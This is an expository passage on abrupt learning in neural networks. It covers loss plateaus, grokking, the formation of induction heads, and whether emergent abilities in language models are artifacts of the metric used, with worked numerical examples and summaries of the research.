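Each weight's speed is proportional to the size of the other weight. If both start at 0.01, they stay equal, and their product follows an S-shaped curve:

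ab = 1 / (1 + 9,999 e^(−4t))

The last column of the table shows a network with a single weight w and loss (1 − w)², which starts at almost the same value.

| Time | a and b | ab | Loss with two weights | Loss with one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.15 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2.30 | 0.705 | 0.497 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 3.45 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

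Between times 0 and 1.15, both weights grow tenfold at a nearly constant percentage rate, but the loss falls by only 2%. Over the next 2.3 units of time, the loss falls almost to zero. Starting both weights at 0.001 instead would double the length of the plateau to 2.30 and leave the length of the drop unchanged.

The single-weight loss falls fastest at the start, as in linear regression. Networks with several layers multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, so they can produce the two-weight curve.

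### Steady growth behind a flat error curve

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) studied plateaus on sparse parity. Each input is a string of n values, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k positions matter. If three positions matter, a guess that includes two of them predicts the label no better than a guess that includes none, so getting closer to the right answer doesn't improve accuracy. The networks saw new random examples at every step, so they couldn't memorize the data.

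Fifteen network designs, some with a single neuron, learned the task for strings of up to 30 values and k up to 4. In nearly all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly.

Three results count against the idea that training wanders at random until it hits on the right positions. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs that began with the same weights took similar amounts of time even when they saw different examples. Making the network much wider would give a random search many more chances at once, but it brought only limited speedups.

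Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant positions grew steadily while the loss was flat. The loss began to improve visibly only once these weights were larger than all those on irrelevant positions.

They proved a version of this for a simplified network, which splits the input into k blocks, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. Each block contains one relevant position. Under gradient flow, the irrelevant weights don't move, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, each relevant weight equals 1/(1 − t) at time t. It reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and grows without limit as t approaches 1.

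The error stays near 50% until the relevant weights are comparable to the combined noise from the irrelevant ones. With 1,000 positions per block, that noise is about 32, and the error first falls below 49% at about time 0.91. So the network does hardly better than chance for about 91% of its training. The proof shows that for k of at least 3, this share approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

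This plateau has a slightly different cause from the one in the two-weight example. Here the useful weights start out as large as the others, and the error is flat because noise masks their effect. In both cases, the growth of each useful weight depends on the other useful weights.

A difficult task doesn't always produce a plateau. In two of the fifteen designs, both wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start.

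### What a transformer does during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers on tasks such as a moving sum. The network reads 16 numbers and writes 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later one is the sum of two neighboring numbers modulo 17. The main experiments used one layer with one attention head and no weight decay. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so training and test loss were practically the same.

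During the plateau, the network had a partial solution that got the first output right, which only requires copying, but mostly failed on the rest. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 0.8. The network's internal states at different output positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The final layer therefore received almost the same input at every position, which probably explains the repetition.

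Meanwhile, the attention head was slowly learning to attend to the numbers each output needs. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of its attention on those numbers rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. The share was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

They then changed the attention during training to see whether it was responsible for the delay:

- Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner. The similarity between its internal states peaked at about 0.6, and only briefly.
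- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer and prolonged the repetition.
- Starting with the embeddings and attention weights of a finished network, and retraining only the later layers, removed the plateau.
- Starting with the finished feed-forward layer, or the finished embeddings and output layer, did not remove it.

The two-weight example predicts the third result. If b is fixed at 1, the loss becomes (1 − a)² and falls immediately. Fixing a instead would also work, but the fourth result shows that the layers of a transformer aren't interchangeable in this way. This may be because attention in this network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in succession, so it could be slow to learn even if every other layer were already correct.

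Gopalani and Hu report that repetition and nearly parallel states also appear early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models. This makes it plausible that language models pass through a similar stage, but it doesn't show that slow attention causes it there, because the interventions were on the small transformers.

### Filling in missing entries

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, found a plateau on a different kind of task. They trained a four-layer transformer to fill in 7 × 7 tables of numbers with about 30% of the entries missing. The tables had rank 2, which means every row is a combination of the same two rows, so the visible entries carry information about the missing ones. Training used 256 new tables at each step and, again, no weight decay. The loss dropped sharply around step 15,000.

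Before the drop, the network copied the visible entries and predicted 0 for the missing ones. At step 4,000, its average squared error on the missing entries was 0.2236. Always predicting 0 would give 2/9, or about 0.222, for tables generated this way, so the network had not yet learned anything about the missing entries.

Attention played almost no part in the copying. When the researchers replaced every attention head's weights with a uniform average during the plateau, the error on the missing entries stayed at 0.2236. Doing the same to the finished network raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218, about the plateau level. By then, many heads attended to entries in the same row or column as the one being predicted.

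The researchers also copied the finished attention weights into the network from step 4,000, but the error on the missing entries was still 0.225. Similarly, in the two-weight example, setting b to 1 while a is still 0.01 leaves the loss at 0.98. A finished part does little to reduce the loss until the parts that work with it have developed, though it may let them develop faster.

Gopalani and colleagues chose this task as a simple stand-in for masked language modeling, where a network fills in missing words. They cite a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, which found that networks trained this way learn grammatical structure suddenly, after a plateau in the loss. Masked language modeling is closer to practical language modeling than the arithmetic and matrix tasks are. Text contains many easier regularities, so a plateau there probably means that the network has stopped improving on those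 and hasn't yet learned the harder structure.

### Hidden progress before grokking

In the experiments so far, the weights changed gradually even though the loss dropped suddenly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found gradual change behind grokking too in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, and then worked out how the trained network adds.

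It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. The score it gives to a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over five values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. The network needs several values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies, because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

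The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. When they kept only the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry these waves, the test loss halved. When they removed those directions instead, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

They used this to build two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the waves at the key frequencies in the network's output. It falls as the rotation method improves, even if memorized answers still interfere with the full output. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only those waves. The removal barely raises the loss if the network relies on memorization, but raises it much more if the network relies on rotation. Training fell into three phases.

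| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifted from using memorized answers to using rotation on its training examples, though this shift wasn't visible in either the training loss or the test loss. The total size of the weights fell during this phase and fell faster during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Four other runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

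Nanda and colleagues acknowledge limits to these measures, which apply to one small network on one task and took a lot of manual work. They identified the key frequencies from the finished network and have no general rule for predicting when test loss will drop.

### Varying the data and the regularization

The same researchers varied the amount of training data and the regularization, meaning any training rule that favors simpler solutions. Networks trained on 30 to 50% of the addition table grokked, taking longer with less data. Those trained on 60% or more generalized at once, while those trained on 10 or 20% hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs.

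The size of the modulus also mattered. With 53 in place of 113, the networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but grokked at 5. With 401, none of the tested settings produced grokking. Networks trained on 5 or 10% of the table only memorized, and those trained on 20 or 30% generalized immediately. This fits Song and Ye's finding that consistent grokking disappears at large primes.

Without weight decay, the network didn't grok and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rotation circuit didn't form. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, produced grokking in all three seeds at dropout rates of 20% and 50%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. The researchers speculate that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the rotation method needs it spread out.

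They then trained small transformers on three other tasks: five-digit addition, predicting a repeated stretch in a random sequence (which the network solves by forming induction heads), and picking out the one large number in a list. With new examples at every step, the loss dropped suddenly, and training and test loss stayed close to each other. In the addition task, the network learned different digits of the answer at different times, and the loss for each digit had its own drop. With a fixed set of 512 or 700 examples, all three tasks showed grokking.

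Based on this evidence, Nanda and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when the kind of sudden change seen in plateaus is combined with limited data and regularization. They call the proposal speculative. Their account of the sudden change resembles the two-weight example. Each part of a circuit is rough at first, so improving one part barely lowers the loss. As the parts improve, the gradients on all of them grow together. They think random starting weights probably contain faint versions of the useful parts, which training then strengthens. The starting value of 0.01 has the same role in the two-weight example, since the weights would never move if both started at exactly 0.

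### Is grokking a plateau that memorization conceals?

In grokking, unlike in a training-loss plateau, the network first memorizes its training examples and performs better on them than on test data. It therefore has to replace a solution that already works on those examples.

The experiments with new and limited data are the best evidence that the two are related, because they change one curve into the other without changing the task.

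| Task | With new or plentiful data | With limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | Plateau and drop | Grokking at intermediate training-set sizes, with suitable weight decay |
| Repeated stretch in a random sequence | Plateau and drop | Grokking with 512 examples |
| Picking out the large number | Plateau and drop | Grokking with 512 examples |
| Five-digit addition | A series of drops | Grokking with 700 examples |
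| Addition modulo 113 | Training and test loss drop together | Grokking with 30 to 50% of the table |

The network also makes gradual progress that neither curve shows. The relevant weights grow during the parity plateau, and the rotation circuit grows before grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* found that critical dimension changes gradually before grokking, which also suggests gradual progress.

Memorization can lengthen the plateau as well as conceal it, as adding a third term to the two-weight example shows. Let m be the part of the answer that the network has memorized for its training examples, so that the training loss is (1 − m − ab)². The weight a then grows at a rate of 2b(1 − m − ab). Before memorization, the term in parentheses is close to 1. If memorization reduces it to 0.01 and holds it there, a and b grow 100 times more slowly, and a plateau of 1.15 units of time becomes one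 of 115. If memorization removes the error completely, a and b stop growing. Weight decay can restart their growth by shrinking m if ab needs less weight than m to produce the same output, as in the theory of Varma and colleagues.

This would explain why Nanda and colleagues needed regularization to get grokking, while the plateaus in both Gopalani studies appeared without weight decay. It fits less easily with the division run of Power and colleagues, which grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues note that cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so some gradient always remains, which may help explain that run. They also suspect that sudden optimizer instabilities, which often accompany grokking without weight decay, act as a hidden form of regularization.

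Grokking also differs from a training-loss plateau in when the jump happens. In modular addition, test loss drops during cleanup, when the generalizing circuit is largely built, so the last part of the delay comes from removing the memorized answers. The plateau has no such stage. The difference may be smaller than it looks, though, because error on the parity task also stays flat until the useful weights outweigh the rest. Memorized answers could have the same effect as those other weights.

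Linear regression is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Its training loss has no plateau that memorization could hide, yet *To Grok Grokking* proves that grokking occurs there, because weight decay slowly shrinks the weights that the training data don't constrain. Grokking therefore doesn't require a sudden change like those seen in plateaus, though such a change may shape grokking in transformers that learn arithmetic.

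The two network designs that learned sparse parity without a plateau could be used to test how far the proposal holds within neural networks. If grokking in neural networks requires an underlying plateau, these designs shouldn't grok when trained on a small fixed set of examples. Barak and colleagues ran their limited-data experiments on a different network, which does have a plateau, so their results don't settle the question.

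## Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

A language model usually predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because it has more text to draw on. Researchers call this use of earlier input, with no change to the weights, in-context learning. Transformers acquire much of it in a short period early in training, at the same time as induction heads form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses this standard case as a case study three times.

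### A circuit of two attention heads

Given the sequence "red 4 blue 9 red", an induction circuit predicts 4 as the next token, because 4 followed "red" last time. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The first, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it.

| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
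| 1 | red | None |
| 2 | 4 | Follows "red" |
| 3 | blue | Follows "4" |
| 4 | 9 | Follows "blue" |
| 5 | red | Follows "9" |

The second head is the induction head. At position 5, where the current token is "red", it attends to position 2, which is marked as following "red", and raises the probability of the token there, which is 4. This matching and copying does not depend on which tokens are involved, so the circuit can continue a passage of random symbols that was not in the training data.

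A standard transformer with one layer can't do this. A head computes how much attention to pay to position 2 using only the tokens at positions 2 and 5, and nothing connects "4" to "red" until another head adds that information.

### The window in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means that the intervening text improves the model's predictions more.

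The gap between the two losses was less than 0.15 early in training. It widened to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window. To identify them, Olsson and colleagues gave the models random sequences that repeat, and checked which heads attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time.

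The change also shows in the ordinary training loss as what they call a bump. The loss keeps falling there, and for a while it falls faster. This is the only part of training in which improvement speeds up. Some individual predictions get worse, though. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became better at finishing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

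One-layer models showed none of these changes. They formed no induction heads, had no bump, and never developed much in-context learning.

The training schedule may partly explain the timing. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues also give an earlier window of about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still increasing for the first 1.5 billion. The schedule can't be the whole cause, since the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no jump.

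### Which evidence is causal

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. The models might learn at that point to combine information across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility and test the link in two further ways.

First, they changed the architecture so that a single head could match against a blend of a token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Second, they removed attention heads one at a time from fully trained models and from snapshots saved during training. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

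| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational | Correlational |
| A changed architecture shifts both | Interventional | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Causal | Not tested |
| Overall rating of the claim that they account for most of it | Strong | Medium | Medium |

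The ratings in the last row are the researchers' own. They did not remove heads from the full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. For those models, the evidence is mainly similar timing and examples. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also help translate between English, French and German. One follows an abstract pattern in which a line's label depends on whether it names, say, a month and an animal or a color and a fruit.

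The timing evidence is also coarser for large models than the phrase "narrow window" suggests. The small models have 200 snapshots at regular intervals. The large ones have 14 or 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. Most of the large models therefore have only one snapshot inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens, and the one before it is at about 2.1 billion. The data show that the change happens early in models of every size, at roughly the same number of tokens, but not that it is as sudden at 13 billion parameters as in a two-layer network.

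In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more exact test of the mechanism in two-layer models. He and his colleagues replaced the previous-token head's attention scores with a rule that always attends to the previous token, and recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. A similar rule for the induction head recovered only about 65%, and a version that also matched two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. So the textbook circuit describes the previous-token head almost completely, but the induction head less fully.

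### Three parts that learn smoothly alone

Small networks trained on artificial tasks show more clearly why the change is abrupt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on short sequences. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a new copy of one of the characters, which the network had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing a fixed label for each character didn't help.

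The loss plateaued at ln 2, or about 0.69, where the network gave equal probability to the two labels it had just read. It was right half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. Then the loss dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network did equally well with characters it had not seen in training.

To find the cause of the plateau, Singh and colleagues extended the product of two weights to a product of three. If all three factors have to be learned, the loss plateaus and then drops. If two are already correct, the third follows a smooth exponential curve as it is learned. They then looked for parts of the real circuit that behave this way by using "clamping", which means setting some of the network's activations to the correct values throughout training and letting the rest learn.

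| Part supplied from the start | Part left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
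| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the first layer, the matching operation and the copying operation interact. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. The clamping experiments show that two parts can be enough to produce a sudden drop if the network has to learn them together. This happened with matching and copying, and with the first layer and matching. The researchers did not test the first layer and copying. The experiments also don't establish that one part has to form first.

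Because clamping is an intervention, it gives stronger evidence about causes than a progress measure does. But the researchers restricted the network to a single induction head for these runs. An unrestricted network forms several, and their effects add together. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although that head alone was enough for 98% accuracy. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make each look unimportant, which is a reason to be cautious about such tests in language models too.

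### Nested scores

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, also traces the abruptness to a chain of dependent steps, but within the attention mechanism. An attention head gives each position a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. In an induction circuit these functions are nested, because the second head's scores depend on the first head's shares, and a further softmax turns the result into probabilities for the answer. According to Reddy, the network learns the logits one after another.

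A simplified calculation shows what nesting does. Suppose each head attends over 100 positions, and all the wrong ones have a score of 0. If the first head gives the right position a score of β, that position's share of the attention is e^β/(e^β + 99). Let the second head's score for its own right position be 8 times that share.

| First head's score β | First head's share on the right position | Second head's share on the right position |
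|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 15% |
| 6 | 80% | 86% |
| 8 | 97% | 96% |

When its score is a quarter of the way to 8, the first head gives the right position seven times as much attention as it did at the start, while the second head has barely changed. The answer depends on the second head, so improving the first hardly reduces the loss at this stage, and the gradient on the first head is small.

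The calculation also suggests why longer inputs should delay the change. A score of 4 gives the first head a share of 36% with 100 positions, but only 5% with 1,000. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads.

Reddy's evidence comes from a minimal attention-only network, which Reddy summarized in a three-parameter model. Singh and colleagues point out that this evidence relies on progress measures, which track correlations. The two accounts agree on the general cause but divide the circuit into different parts, so either division may reflect the researchers' choices.

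### Simpler solutions first

Factors other than slow growth can also prolong a plateau. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence came from a new, randomly chosen chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

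A model predicting the next symbol in the sequence A B A B A A B A could simply count symbols. A makes up five of the eight, so the model would predict A with a probability of about 63%. A better strategy is to count what followed the current symbol, A. B followed it three times and A once, and the best estimate adds one to each count, giving B a probability of 4/6, or 67%. Edelman and colleagues call these the unigram and bigram strategies. An induction head that averages over all earlier matches, which they call a statistical induction head, carries out the bigram strategy.

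The networks began by giving all symbols equal probability. They soon moved to the unigram strategy and stayed near it for a long time while the loss improved only slightly. Then the loss dropped again and they switched to the bigram strategy. One-layer networks never made this second change. When each symbol depended on the two before it, networks moved from equal probabilities to unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams.

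The researchers then asked whether the unigram stage helps or delays learning the better solution. They trained networks on chains for which counting symbols is useless. These networks learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain, so the simple solution seems to delay the better one.

Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests why. The first gradient step pushes the second layer toward the right solution but wrongly pushes the first layer to attend to the current token instead of the previous one. The first layer gets a useful gradient only once the second has begun to align. Until then, the two layers together approximate the unigram strategy. But when the researchers trained the simplified model, it spent little or no time on the unigram strategy, so it explains the order of the stages better than the length of the plateau.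 Their evidence that full transformers also learn the second layer first is less clear.

Networks also found partial solutions to the other tasks. Singh's networks narrowed the answer to two labels before they could choose between them, and the moving-sum networks of Gopalani and Hu copied the first number before they could add. A partial solution can prolong a plateau as memorized answers do, by shrinking the gradient on the parts of the network that would remove the remaining error. Unlike memorized answers, though, the unigram strategy works equally well on new sequences, so it leaves no gap between training and test performance.

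### What sets the timing

Induction heads form later when the data is more varied. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters and, separately, the number of labels, and each change delayed the drop. Adding characters slowed only the matching part, and adding labels slowed only copying. They suggest that language models with larger vocabularies may form induction heads later, because copying is harder with more tokens to choose from.

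*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) puts numbers on a similar effect. In a task where a network has to recall which item was paired with which in its input, the length of the plateau followed

T = 0.55 × (number of tokens in the vocabulary)^0.79 × (number of pairs in the input)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes the plateau about 1.7 times longer, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times longer. The formula fits the measurements closely (R² = 0.982), but its exponents are specific to this task and network, so we shouldn't expect them to hold for text.

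The data also determine whether a network needs the circuit. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, and found that in-context learning depends on properties of natural language such as burstiness, the tendency of items to appear in clusters. For example, a character's name may appear many times in one chapter of a novel and nowhere else, so the recent text helps predict it more than anything the weights could store. Reddy's minimal network reproduced these results. Burstiness, a large number of distinct items and a skewed distribution of frequencies all affected the balance between in-context learning and in-weights learning, where a network stores the answers in its weights.

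### Grokking without memorization, emergence without scale

Olsson and colleagues compare their result to grokking because both happen abruptly during training, but any plateau and drop would meet that criterion. Their models never saw the same training text twice, so they could not have fitted a fixed set of examples and only later generalized. The measure is loss, which is continuous. The closest match among the four curves is therefore a plateau and drop, although the plateau appears only in the in-context learning score. The model's overall loss keeps falling before the window as the model learns other things.

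Limited data would turn the change into grokking, as it did in the repeated-sequence task of Nanda and colleagues. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) reports that networks switch sharply from memorizing to generalizing in context as the variety of training tasks grows, and attributes the switch to the different speeds at which the two solutions develop. Accounts of grokking describe the same competition. It doesn't always end with the general solution, however. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can fade after long enough training when more than one solution is available.

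The link to emergent abilities is weaker than the shared word "emergent" suggests. In-context learning is a new capability, and the few-shot tests used by Wei and colleagues depend on it. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters score about the same after the training window in which induction heads form. The large models predict better overall, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of the context. Since even the small models have induction heads, the formation of these heads can't explain why GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped at 13 billion parameters.

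A sudden change during training could still produce a jump across model sizes if larger models went through it sooner. If every model were trained for the same number of steps, the small ones would stop before the change and the large ones after it. Singh and colleagues saw a small version of this in networks with only one active head in the second layer, which all learned the task, but later than the network with eight. In the language models, though, the window came at about the same number of tokens at every size, so differences in timing don't seem to produce a jump across sizes for induction heads themselves. They might for circuits that take longer to form. Testing that would require saving many snapshots of each model in a series and checking whether the ability appears suddenly in each one, and earlier in the larger ones.

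Depth is the other possible link. In-context learning does jump between one-layer and two-layer models, because a standard one-layer transformer can't build the circuit however long it trains. If an ability needed a longer chain of heads, the score would jump at the smallest model with enough layers. The altered one-layer models show that such a jump depends on which computations the architecture allows, and that the number of parameters matters only insofar as it comes with more layers.

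## How the choice of metric creates jumps

Language models can improve at a task as they get larger while their score stays at zero, because many metrics give no credit for a partly right answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many reported emergent abilities. They kept the models' answers fixed, changed only the scoring, and found that the jumps they examined went away. They attribute the jumps to metrics that turn a smooth improvement into a sharp one, and to test sets too small to detect the weak performance of small models.

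### Why long answers score near zero

Suppose the loss per token falls steadily as models grow. The probability p that a model gets a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises steadily too. Exact match counts an answer as right only if all of its L tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

exact match = p^L

The table applies this to a ten-token answer. The model sizes are based on the illustrative assumption that loss is inversely proportional to the square root of size.

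| Model size | Loss per token | p | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 3.8 | 0.357 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 43 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 180 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 4,800 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first model to the second, the expected number of wrong tokens drops from 5 to 3, but exact match rises by less than three percentage points. From the second to the third, the expected number drops from 3 to 1 and exact match rises by 32 points. The last column, L(1 − p), changes linearly with p. It approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

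Schaeffer and colleagues write the per-token loss as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters and α is negative. Exact match on an answer of L tokens is then exp(−L(N/c)^α), so a longer answer has the same effect as a smaller model. With α = −0.5, as in the table, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to score as well on ten tokens as on one. On a logarithmic axis of model size, lengthening the answer therefore moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. The curve looks like a jump because this shift brings its flat beginning into the plot, whereas for one-token answers that part lies at very small sizes.

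Errors on different tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal p, and the metric would add no distortion. Real tasks fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

The formula can reproduce a well-known jump. In a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, described in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A power law for per-token loss that passes through the first and last scores gives 10% for the middle model. This is a weak test, since it fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to three points. The fit also requires the loss on addition answers to fall about twentyfold while the model grows 29-fold.

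Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as one reason to expect such a smooth decline, but those laws describe the average loss over a large body of text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that the loss on a particular answer is a different quantity. The average can fall smoothly even if the loss on addition problems does not.

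### Small test sets, thresholds and logarithmic axes

A model with a true exact-match score of 0.001 gets every question wrong on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 is 0.905. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can register, which is 1 divided by the number of questions. A reported score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true score as high as about 3%.

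Multiple-choice tests also distort improvement, because a question counts as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the question's score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses this as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous hidden score, τ is the threshold and A is the benchmark's reported accuracy. If Z is the same for every question and grows in proportion to the logarithm of model size, accuracy goes from 0 to 1 at a single size.

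Questions usually vary in difficulty, which makes the change in accuracy more gradual. If the hidden score Z is normally distributed across questions with standard deviation σ, its average has to rise by about 2.6σ for accuracy to go from 10% to 90%. A threshold therefore produces a sharp jump only if the average rises quickly relative to σ.

The horizontal axis also affects how a curve looks. Researchers usually plot scale logarithmically because they increase it by multiples. In the table above, sizes 1 to 43 take up about 45% of a logarithmic axis but less than 1% of a linear one. On a linear axis, the flat start would be invisible, and the curve would seem to rise immediately and then level off.

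### Partial credit for arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples, the models had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

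The survey disputes this reading of the plots, noting that even the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths. It also questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The outputs may still change gradually, but a model with a better edit distance isn't necessarily better at addition.

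The survey's other main objection is that the plot with extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a steep rise look gentle. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy rises from below 10% in smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. A logarithmic axis would have the same effect on the ten-token scores above, which increase 29-fold at the first step and only 1.5-fold at the last. So the jump in accuracy remains, though the extra data show that small models had nonzero scores, from which someone could have tried to extrapolate. Four models are also too few to settle the shape of the curve, since the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

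Showing afterwards that improvement was smooth is also different from predicting it. In Quanta Magazine (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the work doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Schaeffer and colleagues had already measured all four models, so they didn't have to forecast a larger model's score.

### Which benchmark scores jump

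Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They reasoned that if abilities appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under every reasonable metric. They counted jumps with an emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results in a model series by the typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had compiled a list of jumps by hand. His list covered only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

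The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, because the most common metrics would account for many of the jumps in any case. The survey objects to the cutoff, which it gives as an emergence score of 100, and suggests that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. Its example is four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, a series with an emergence score of only 8.5. That is also below 20, so the example is better evidence against the formula than against the cutoff of 100.

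"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that a few jumps could appear by luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the figure as about a million).

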